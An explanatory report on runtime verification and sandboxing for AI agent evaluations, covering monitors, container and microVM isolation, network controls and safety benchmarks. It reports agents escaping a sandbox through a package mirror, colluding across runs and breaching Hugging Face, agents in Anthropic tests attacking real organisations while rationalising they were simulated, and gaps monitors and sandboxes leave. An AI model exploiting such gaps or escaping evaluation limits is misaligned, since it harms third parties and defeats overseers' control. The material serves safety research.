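# Runtime Verification and Sandboxing as Research Methods for Studying AI Agents

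## What runtime verification and sandboxing are

Runtime verification and sandboxing are two computer science techniques that researchers use to study AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools as well as writing text. Runtime verification checks an actual run of a system against a precisely stated rule. Sandboxing confines the run so that the system can reach only the files, machines and networks that the experimenter has provided. Both techniques are older than language models. A 2001 workshop established "runtime verification" as the name of a field, and computer scientists were using "sandboxing" to mean confining untrusted code by 1993. To measure how often an agent misbehaves, researchers need sandboxing so that they can let it misbehave, and runtime verification so that they can recognise when it does.

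### The agent loop

A run begins when the harness, the software around the model, sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as ones for reading a file, sending an email or executing a command. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out the call. It appends the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses its next call based on the result. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer without another tool call or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

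By then any effects have already occurred, and the final answer is just more generated text. Suppose a user asks for more disk space and the agent ends with "Done, I removed the old log files." The agent may have deleted only three log files, with the user's permission, or it may also have deleted a database and not mentioned it. More generally, Ferrando (2026) explains in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that the model's text is not enough to assess an agent's behaviour because a tool request may change an outside system and a delegated task may go on running somewhere else.

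Inspecting tool calls one at a time does not solve the problem either, because a call can be dangerous for reasons that do not appear in it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a money transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion that is dangerous because no one approved it. An agent can also complete its task correctly but break a rule on the way. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore adopt a success rate that counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its actions satisfied the safety rule.

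### Approval before deletion

An agent might be allowed to delete a file only after someone has approved the deletion. In one run, the agent lists a folder, obtains approval to delete a.txt, deletes a.txt and then deletes b.txt. The trace is the ordered record of the messages, calls and results in that run. The specification is the exact statement of the rule, which is that every deletion of a file must come after an approval to delete that file. Researchers usually write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for claims about order in time. The monitor is a program that reads the trace event by event. For this rule, it only needs to keep a list of approved files, which it adds to after each approval and checks at each deletion. When the agent deletes b.txt, the monitor doesn't find that file on the list, so it returns the verdict that the run has violated the specification.

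Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, state this mathematically. A specification defines a set *L* of acceptable traces, and checking a trace *w* means deciding whether *w* belongs to *L*. The specification's exact wording matters, because a looser rule, requiring only that some approval come before any deletion, would have allowed the deletion of b.txt.

A monitor often can't judge a rule true or false while a run is still in progress. If an agent has deleted only approved files so far, its next call might still delete an unapproved one. Leucker and Schallhart therefore add a third verdict, inconclusive. Their monitors should return true or false as soon as no continuation of the run could change the answer, and inconclusive until then. For the rule that the agent may delete only approved files, a monitor can return false at any step but has to wait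 until the run ends to return true. It can return true earlier for a rule like "Delete nothing before the backup finishes", which can no longer be broken once the backup has finished with nothing deleted.

Kekatos and colleagues applied a coarse version of the approval rule to STAC, a published collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks ordinary but the sequence causes harm. Chain 395 consists of four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Their software discarded the two read-only calls and reduced the others to an approval followed by a destructive action. The monitor did not fire on this chain because the approval came first. It did fire on chain 0, which exported data without any approval.

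Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor missed one in chain 395, even though it applied its rule correctly. The "approval" was one of the calls in the chain, which the software recognised by its name, and nothing in the reduced trace shows that a person agreed to anything. Ferrando warns against a similar mistake, which is to treat a model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval.

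### Model checking, testing and LLM judges

Runtime verification grew out of model checking. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu, who did some of the early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted something between full formal verification and ordinary testing. A model checker takes a mathematical model of a system, in effect a map of its possible states and the steps between them. It determines whether every possible execution of that model satisfies a property. But someone must first build the model, and the number of states tends to grow very quickly as systems get larger. A monitor examines one execution of the real system, which takes far less work and needs no model.

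Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, notes that formally verifying neural networks is NP-hard and that current language models are too large for exhaustive verification to be computationally feasible. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise describes static verification of a whole pipeline containing a language model as impractical for now, and treats runtime verification as a complement to static verification rather than a replacement. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system a black box when no reliable model of it exists and an observer can learn about it only through its executions. An agent is a black box in this sense even if its developer has published the weights, because the weights do not give a usable description of which tool calls the agent will make.

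*Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes the method as precise about the single trace it analyses but limited in how much of a system's behaviour it covers. This limit matters most for rare failures. If an agent deletes an unapproved file in one run out of a thousand, and a researcher monitors fifty independent runs, there is a 95% chance that the monitor will correctly find no violation in any of them.

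Koohestani designed AgentGuard to recover some of that coverage. The software records an agent's moves between states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", estimates the probability of each move from the observed frequencies, and runs a model checker on the resulting statistical model. It can then calculate, for instance, the maximum probability that the agent will reach a successful fix. In Koohestani's proof of concept, which uses a bug-repairing agent, the developer still has to define the states by hand. The probabilities describe the learned model, though, which omits any kind of behaviour that never appeared in the traces.

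Like runtime verification, testing examines only some executions. Testers usually fix a set of inputs and predict the output for each, which suits agents poorly because many different sequences of calls may be acceptable for one task. Leucker and Schallhart consider oracle-based testing closer to runtime verification. In this form, the tester supplies only inputs, and a separate program, the oracle, decides whether the behaviour was right. Testers typically write an oracle directly, while runtime verification generates the monitor from a specification and leaves the choice of inputs to others. An agent experiment usually combines the two, with a benchmark supplying the tasks and the monitor serving as the oracle. Even a monitor with a perfect rule will report nothing about approvals if no task gives the agent a reason to delete anything.

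Researchers also ask a second language model to read a trace and decide whether the run was safe. Such an LLM judge needs no formal rule and can assess things that a monitor of tool calls cannot, such as whether an email is threatening. Kekatos and colleagues place the meaning of free text outside the scope of their method. But the judge has no fixed criterion, so its verdict may change with the model, the prompt or chance. Two correct monitors that apply the same rule to the same trace must agree, and MonPoly and DejaVu, which were developed independently, flagged exactly the same STAC chains when Kekatos and colleagues ran both. Dantas and colleagues list evaluation by an LLM judge without ground truth among the features that put a study at high risk of bias. They also call specification the bottleneck of the field. Chain 395 illustrates the problem, because the rule accepts the wrong thing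 as an approval, and applying it consistently does not make the verdict right.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the names that computer scientists still use for two kinds of rule. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually stops. The deletion rule is a safety property, while "the agent eventually removes every file that the user asked it to remove" is a liveness property. "Safety" is narrower here than in ordinary speech, because an agent that never revokes a temporary password breaks a liveness property but may still do plenty of harm.

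Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let *P* be the set of executions that satisfy a property.

- *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside *P* for every possible continuation β. At some identifiable point, in other words, the damage is beyond repair.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ lies in *P*. However badly things have gone so far, the required event can still occur.

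They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction "delete the approved file and nothing else" combines a safety property, never deleting anything else, with a liveness property, eventually deleting the approved file.

A monitor can report a safety violation at the call that commits it, but it cannot report a violation of a pure liveness property while the run continues, because the agent might still take the missing action. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because it then has an identifiable moment of failure. An example is "The agent revokes the password within ten steps of creating it"; *SoK* gives a similar example of an alarm that must fire within *k* steps. The harness's limit on the length of a run also helps, since the agent can no longer take a missing action once the run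 ends.

### During the run or afterwards

An online monitor reads each event as the agent produces it. It has to keep pace with the agent, and the time and memory it uses become part of the system under study. But the harness can still act on the monitor's verdict during the run. It can hold a tool call until the monitor has checked it, and drop the call if the check fails. Strictly speaking, runtime verification is only the detection, and Leucker and Schallhart treat intervention as something other methods build on it.

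An offline monitor reads stored traces, so it cannot prevent an agent's actions, but it suits research very well. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so if researchers test two rules on fresh runs, part of any difference in the results may come from the agent. With stored traces, they can test both rules on identical behaviour. Kekatos and colleagues replayed traces that other groups had published instead of running agents themselves. Some of the traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and other content that an agent reads. AgentDojo comes with about 36,700 recorded runs. The weakness of replay is that the recorded agent cannot react to the monitor. If a monitor had blocked one of its calls, the agent might have given up, asked the user, or found another way to the same end, and a stored trace cannot show which.

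### From fault isolation to agent experiments

"Sandbox" is a vaguer word than "monitor". *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* reports that programmers trying to define it often end up listing products. The paper proposes defining a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism for imposing a security policy on software components.

An early published use of the term "sandboxing" is in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993), which describes a way to run untrusted modules inside a larger program without the overhead of giving each module its own address space. The method loads each module into a separate portion of the program's memory, called its "fault domain", and rewrites the module's machine code so that it cannot write outside that portion, whatever the module's purpose.

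*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces sandboxing from older security principles, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, through fault isolation, virtual machines and containers to agent research. Virtual machines made it possible to observe a program from outside, using a privileged monitor that inspects the guest system. Cyber ranges, which are contained networks for practising attack and defence, then made confinement an experimental method, because an analyst could fix what the attacker had access to, watch the defence and replay the exercise. The paper defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture, so a container alone is not enough. The sandbox's description also includes the risk that the controls do not remove. For an agent that deletes files, the sandbox would include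 a copied folder to work in, a boundary around it, a log of the agent's calls, a way to stop the run, and a saved trace with the software versions that produced it.

A sandbox's boundary applies to an action regardless of what the action means. An agent without network access can't leak a password, but it also can't send the report the user wanted. If it has write access to a folder, it can delete any file there, approved or not. A monitor can distinguish approved deletions from unapproved ones if both appear in the trace as deletions with the file names. Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical in the monitor's input but the rule requires different answers for them, no monitor restricted to that input can be right about both. Suppose the agent writes and runs a short script that deletes files, and the monitor's input contains only the command that started the script. The monitor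 does not fire because its input contains no deletion. The sandbox's boundary still applies to the script, so the files it deletes are the experimenter's copies.

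## How an experiment isolates an agent

An agent's commands have to run inside the sandbox, but its model usually runs on a provider's servers, where the researcher cannot sandbox it. Evaluation software therefore keeps the harness outside the sandbox, where it queries the model, sends the commands the model requests into the sandbox, and retrieves the results. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for the design, since a command can enter the sandbox only if Inspect sends it.

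### One tool call in Inspect

AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, gives an example in which an agent must check whether the current folder contains a file called bar.txt.

1. Inspect starts a container, which is a group of processes with its own separate view of files and network, and copies bar.txt into it. Every run gets its own container, so runs don't interfere with each other's files.
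2. Inspect sends the question to the model, along with a description of a tool called list_files.
3. The model replies with a call to list_files and the name of the folder.
4. The code of list_files starts in the main evaluation process, outside the container. Through a function called sandbox(), it requests the command ls, which lists a folder's contents.
5. Docker, the program that manages the container, runs ls inside it and returns the output.
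6. Inspect adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model answers "Yes".
7. Inspect compares the answer with the expected one and removes the container.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because, even when an experiment requests a Docker sandbox, only the work that a tool sends through sandbox() runs in the container. If list_files had used Python's own function for listing a folder, it would have listed a folder on the researcher's machine, and the agent would still have received a plausible-looking answer. Inspect's web_search tool doesn't use the sandbox, so it keeps working when the container has no network.

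The way a sandbox returns a command's results can also distort an experiment. By default, Inspect's Docker sandbox keeps only the last 10 MB of a command's output, and it reports success even when it has cut off the beginning. An agent searching a very long log might miss an entry because of this cutoff, and the miss would be scored as the agent's mistake. AISI's *Sandboxes*, the documentation for writing new sandbox types, distinguishes a command that ran past its deadline from a sandbox that did not respond. A scorer that treats both as wrong answers will lower the agent's score whenever the sandbox fails to respond.

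Output from the sandbox is also untrusted, because the agent's commands produced it. AISI writes that sandboxed agents may one day use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own Python code, and says it is considering defences.

### Tooling, host and network

AISI's guidance on choosing a sandbox classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
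- **Host** isolation stops the agent from escaping to, or compromising, the machine on which the sandbox runs.
- **Network** isolation controls which outside systems the agent can contact.

The file-deleting agent from the previous section might need only tools to list files, request approval and delete files. It cannot run its own code, so an ordinary container with no network is probably enough. If the researcher gives it a command line instead, it can write and run its own programs. Limiting its tools then restricts it very little, and the researcher has to rely on the host boundary. An agent that attacks a practice server needs a command line and a connection to that server. Its network rules must allow connections only to the practice server, and a virtual machine is safer than a container.

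AISI recommends stronger isolation for more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations, and it expects the technical lead and the senior person responsible to decide case by case. Its toolkit offers Docker for getting started, Kubernetes for larger simulated environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. When AISI released the toolkit in August 2025, it was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

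METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, runs its experiments on Hawk, a platform built around Inspect. METR's *Isolation Levels* defines two settings. Under "strict", containers run without special privileges, do not use the host's kernel (the core of its operating system) and can reach only the addresses the researcher has allowed for that set of evaluations. Under "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's own configuration determines what it can reach. METR advises using strict for any evaluation that can run under it.

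Researchers often run tasks that other people wrote. Under the strict setting, the configuration file of such a task cannot enable network access. Hawk also will not start an evaluation if it cannot apply all of the setting's controls, so researchers find out about a missing control before the run, when it can do no harm.

The axes can overlap. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR treats enabling such a tool as granting network access, even though the researcher appears only to be adding a tool.

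### What the sandbox shares with its host

A program must make a system call to the kernel to read a file or open a connection. METR compares its four kinds of sandbox by which kernel handles the agent's system calls, because code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel may be enough to let an agent escape. A careless setting may also be enough, such as one that lets the container write to a folder on the host. Inspect blocks writable host folders by default, because an agent could use one to change the configuration of later runs. But its checks do not cover every dangerous setting, and a container with full privileges can still give an agent access to the host. AISI also warns researchers not to rely on running the agent as an ordinary user, because a capable model may obtain administrator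 rights inside its container.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the two. The substitute is a program on the host that answers the agent's system calls itself, and the host in turn restricts which calls gVisor can make. An attack written for the host's kernel therefore meets different code. This can confuse a researcher who checks the isolation from inside. gVisor emulates some interfaces that a container locks, so a gVisor sandbox may look less secure than a container when it is in fact more so. METR's advice is to judge by whether anything reached the host.

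A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To get further, it would have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the physical one. METR offers one kind of microVM that uses Kata, which starts microVMs in place of containers, and another that runs on Nitro, the hypervisor in Amazon's cloud. Commercial tools have also moved toward microVMs. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox for coding agents that gives each agent its own microVM because containers share the host's kernel. An agent in such a sandbox can start its own containers because the Docker service it uses exists only inside the microVM, according to the University of Cambridge's guidance for staff.

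| Sandbox | What answers the agent's system calls | What must fail for the agent to reach the host | Side effects on an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or a setting that exposes the host | Fewest limits on what software runs |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel, running as a program on the host | gVisor, and then the host's restrictions on gVisor | Emulated interfaces; no graphics processors |
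| Kata microVM | Its own kernel | The hypervisor or its links to the host | No graphics processors or 32-bit programs; slow program starts in some modes |
| Nitro microVM | Its own kernel | Amazon's hypervisor or its links to the host | No graphics processors; 32-bit programs off by default; fixed processor and memory shares |

How much isolation slows an agent depends heavily on what the agent is doing. METR timed Kata on half a processor with a loop that starts one small program after another. The loop started about 35 programs a second in the most restrictive network mode, against about 410 in the open mode. Most of this gap comes from record-keeping, because in the restrictive mode each program waits until the system has recorded its start. With eight loops running at once, the totals were about 190 and 360 a second, and with 64 there was no difference. An agent that compiles a program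 file by file would lose a lot of time, while one that spends most of its run waiting for the model would lose very little.

If runs have a time limit, a slower sandbox can lower an agent's score. A sandbox that is incompatible with software the agent needs can also lower it. For instance, a browser's built-in sandbox fails inside a Nitro microVM, so an agent could fail a web task there but succeed in a container. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both ran in the same kind of sandbox with the same resources, or if the researcher has checked that the difference has no effect.

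AISI also publishes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

### Egress, package mirrors and credentials

An agent that cannot escape its virtual machine can still do damage over a network connection, so rules on egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) are as much a part of the boundary as the kernel.

A researcher using Inspect can give an agent internet access by accident. If the researcher supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect writes one that switches the network off. If the researcher does supply one, perhaps just to raise the memory limit, it replaces Inspect's version completely. Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so the agent will be online unless the researcher's configuration includes a line that switches the network off.

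METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the stricter approach of blocking everything and then listing exceptions. A researcher might allow only the two servers from which Python programs download packages. On the strict setting, Hawk usually sends this traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which by default accepts only requests that read data. A request to read a page can still carry information out in the page's address, and the proxy has no control over what the receiving server does with it. In some of Hawk's other configurations, an agent can upload data to any allowed server.

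Many laboratories avoid direct downloads by running a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the public internet and keeps copies. The sandbox then needs to reach only the mirror. But the mirror is online, so the agent is cut off from the internet only as long as the mirror does nothing for it except deliver packages. A flaw in the mirror's software could let the agent reach the internet.

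Credentials also extend a sandbox's boundary, because an agent that holds a password or key can reach whatever it unlocks. The harness needs access to the model, but the sandbox does not. In Hawk, a trusted process outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model using a short-lived token, and the agent's environment contains neither a key nor the address of the service that accepts it. The same reasoning applies to reference solutions and hidden tests, which METR suggests putting in a separate container with no network. The agent then has no network route to them, but the harness can still read them from outside to score the run.

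Even a sandbox with almost no network access can reveal information to the agent inside it. In one experiment, AISI limited network access to internal connections to language models and prompted an agent, OpenClaw, to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. Some of the clues were in network settings and security certificates. An agent may behave differently if it can work out who is testing it, so such clues can affect a result even if nothing escapes the sandbox.

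### OpenAI's ExploitGym runs

In July 2026, several of these assumptions failed at once at OpenAI. The company was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that the test environment could access the network only to install packages through an internally hosted mirror. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone. Instead, agents reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the benchmark.

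OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the sandbox's boundary depended on the package mirror, which had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the mirror's developer knew about. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that blocking direct internet access was not enough when the agents could reach shared services that had wider access. Many runs also used the same credential for the mirror.

The shared mirror also undermined the second part of the design, because agents in separate runs used it to exchange messages. These exchanges would have damaged the experiment even if nothing had left OpenAI's network. If agents share discoveries across a hundred runs, the runs are no longer separate trials and their success rate means little. The scores were also flawed because ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can find an exploit, and an agent that gets the answer from somewhere else passes without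 finding one.

Some of the pressure came from the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. It also reports that agents were more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Some of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution, in which case a persistent agent could make progress only by going outside the exercise.

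OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the mirror. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, the day after another security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report, also describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

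The instruments were working, at least in part, but no one had a rule for how to respond to an alert during an experiment. OpenAI has since told responders to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has removed the mirror from the research environment and now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code. It is also replacing the single route that failed with two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster.

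OpenAI also requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied this failure closely and used what it learned to improve its monitoring of such behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch new kinds of failure.

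The harness also had a large influence. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when they ran with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task). OpenAI had left out production safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The finding is preliminary, but it means that misbehaviour rates may differ greatly between harnesses.

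### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's failure was simpler. Its evaluations included capture-the-flag challenges in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. In these challenges, an agent has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. In six runs, agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

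Anthropic found the runs only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began reviewing stored transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office objected that Anthropic had given no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

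Routine checks could easily have missed the six runs, which were only about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of the six. The cause, an open network, was much easier to find, because a test connection from inside the environment could have revealed it before the first run. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that would have helped.

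The false statement in the prompt also made the traces hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a real company after hearing that everything around it is simulated may be reckless, or it may simply have believed the experimenter. The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on.
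- Claude Mythos 5 considered that its actions might be real and harmful, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns against concluding much from the newer models' apparently better behavior, because the three models were in different scenarios and no one had designed a comparison.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed over the following weeks. In July it called them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security but also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its audits before release had given no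 warning of misalignment this severe. The faulty setup had revealed a problem that the intended tests missed, but it lacked the controls needed to separate the model's contribution from the prompt's. Anthropic has since built a controlled version, a deliberately misconfigured challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope.

It also concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation and added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a list of practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's interface, and the keys must stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators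 should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. In two of the three July incidents, the agent had turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target.

Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the statement about access becomes false, and a trace can't show whether the agent broke a rule or relied on the false statement. An instruction not to access the internet still applies, so the researcher can count any use of the internet as a violation.

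### An evaluation with the internet switched on

In the UK institute's case, the experiment deliberately included internet access. According to Anthropic, AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model was again running without cyber safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after this incident and its own.

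Internet access can make a test more realistic, and some tasks are impossible without it. But once the network is open, isolation alone does not control what the agent does, so the remaining option is to restrict its actions. For high-risk runs, METR therefore recommends that a person review tool calls live and be ready to end the run.

Anthropic's August practices take a similar approach. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. The evaluator must give a written list of permitted targets and actions to a monitor that tracks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the list is vague about which targets are allowed, the monitor has no firm basis for stopping a run.

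## Test environments and what their results support

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but an agent in an empty sandbox has nothing to do. Before a run, the researcher has to supply files, programs, accounts and often other people for the agent to deal with. These contents determine which kinds of misbehaviour the experiment can find. For example, an agent can leak a confidential document only if the sandbox contains one.

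### Four ways to furnish a sandbox

The most direct way to build a test environment is to install real software in a container. If the agent has a real command line and file system, deleting a file removes it from the disk, and the researcher can check the disk afterwards. The agent can also do things that no one planned for, such as writing a script that deletes the file indirectly. But destructive commands take effect too, so the experiment depends entirely on the isolation described in the previous section to contain the damage.

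A test agent shouldn't post on a live website, so researchers can install a local copy if the site's software is available for anyone to install. GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code, is one example. A local GitLab works like a company's because it is the same program, although its users and documents are invented. Each site needs a server, accounts and believable data. Many commercial sites have no installable version, so researchers have to build an imitation.

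A stub is a small program that takes the place of a real command or service. When the agent calls it, the stub records the arguments and returns an answer the researcher prepared. An agent that runs a command to publish a website might read "deployment succeeded" even though the website hasn't changed. The same call always gets the same answer, which makes runs easy to compare. But if the agent then opens the website to check, it may find the old version, and its next step will partly be a reaction to that contradiction.

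The quickest way to add a tool is to have a language model make up the tool's results. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues did this in ToolEmu (2023), an early framework for finding risky agent behaviour. The researcher wrote only a description of each tool, and a second language model generated plausible results for the agent's calls. An agent could therefore be tested on transferring money without a working banking system. Because no real system produced the results, the simulated tool could contradict itself or return something the real one never would. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen.

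| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in a container | High for the installed programs | Good if the researcher fixes the versions and resets the container | Moderate; the checks must allow for many ways of doing a task | Destructive commands really run |
| Local copies of websites | High for how the site works, lower for its content and users | Good after a reset, though page loading may vary | High; each site needs a server, accounts and data | As for other real software |
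| Stubs | Low outside the prepared answers | Exact for the same call | Low for each tool, but each task needs its own answers | Very low if every dangerous call goes to a stub |
| Tools simulated by a language model | Plausible answers with no real system behind them | Poor, because the answers vary | Low for each new tool, plus a model query for every call | Very low |

### AgentDojo and τ-bench

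Some benchmarks use environments that fall between a stub and real software. In AgentDojo (2024), the benchmark of planted instructions from the first section, the emails, files and bank accounts are data inside a Python program, and the tools are functions that read or change those data. An email that the agent sends appears in the sent folder, where a later call can find it. AgentDojo has four such environments: an office with email, a calendar and a file store; a messaging workspace modelled on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank.

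AgentDojo's 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill. The emails, files and web pages the agent reads contain slots where researchers can insert an attacker's text, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. After the run, one check tests whether the agent completed the user's task, and another tests whether it did what the attacker wanted. An agent may do both or neither, so the benchmark can distinguish an agent that resists attacks from one that is too weak to carry them out.

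τ-bench (2024), from the company Sierra, puts the agent in the role of a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent doesn't see. The scoring code then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

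This comparison takes little compute and is consistent, but it doesn't check the steps the agent took. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing an order. If the agent makes the right change without asking, the database ends up the same and the agent passes. As with the rule about approved deletions, the missing confirmation is visible only in the trace. The simulated customer is another source of error because it may leave out a detail the agent needs, causing the agent to fail through no fault of its own.

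### OpenAgentSafety

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, criticized most agent safety benchmarks for relying on simulated tools, narrow tasks or short exchanges. In their benchmark, the agent works in a container with five real tools: a file system, a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a messaging tool. The browser opens local copies of GitLab, OwnCloud (for sharing files) and Plane (for tracking work). The messaging tool connects the agent to simulated colleagues and customers, whose goals may conflict with the user's.

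The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations with different people and social situations, and checked the resulting 356 tasks themselves. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. In some tasks, the user has a harmful aim. In others, the user means well but a colleague or customer tries to manipulate the agent, or no one has bad intentions but the agent could take an easy, unsafe shortcut. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a company's private code repository public, and several models did so. In another, GPT-4o finished its work by writing a secret key directly into the program's code.

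Each task comes with a Python script that inspects the files, databases and websites after the run and returns "unsafe" if it finds a specific kind of damage. GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge, separately reads the trace and labels the run as safe, unsafe and complete, unsafe but incomplete, or a failure. A failure means the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculated the unsafe rates only over runs that reached it.

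| Model | Unsafe according to the judge (%) | Unsafe according to the script (%) | Judge found the run safe, script found damage (%) | Never reached the danger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.06 | 49.06 | 14.95 | 39.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.20 | 32.85 | 9.17 | 40.30 |
| GPT-5 | 52.58 | 52.15 | 13.79 | 34.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.23 | 32.44 | 6.91 | 46.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.78 | 32.78 | 6.67 | 48.90 |
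| GPT-4o | 65.80 | 32.64 | 5.69 | 45.00 |
| o3-mini | 72.73 | 32.32 | 6.57 | 43.30 |

The ranking of the models depends on whether the judge or the script scores them. o3-mini has the worst score from the judge and the best from the script, while GPT-5 has one of the better scores from the judge and the worst from the script. One likely reason is that the script counts only damage the agent managed to do, so an agent that tries to leak a file and fails is rated safe, while a more capable agent that succeeds is rated unsafe.

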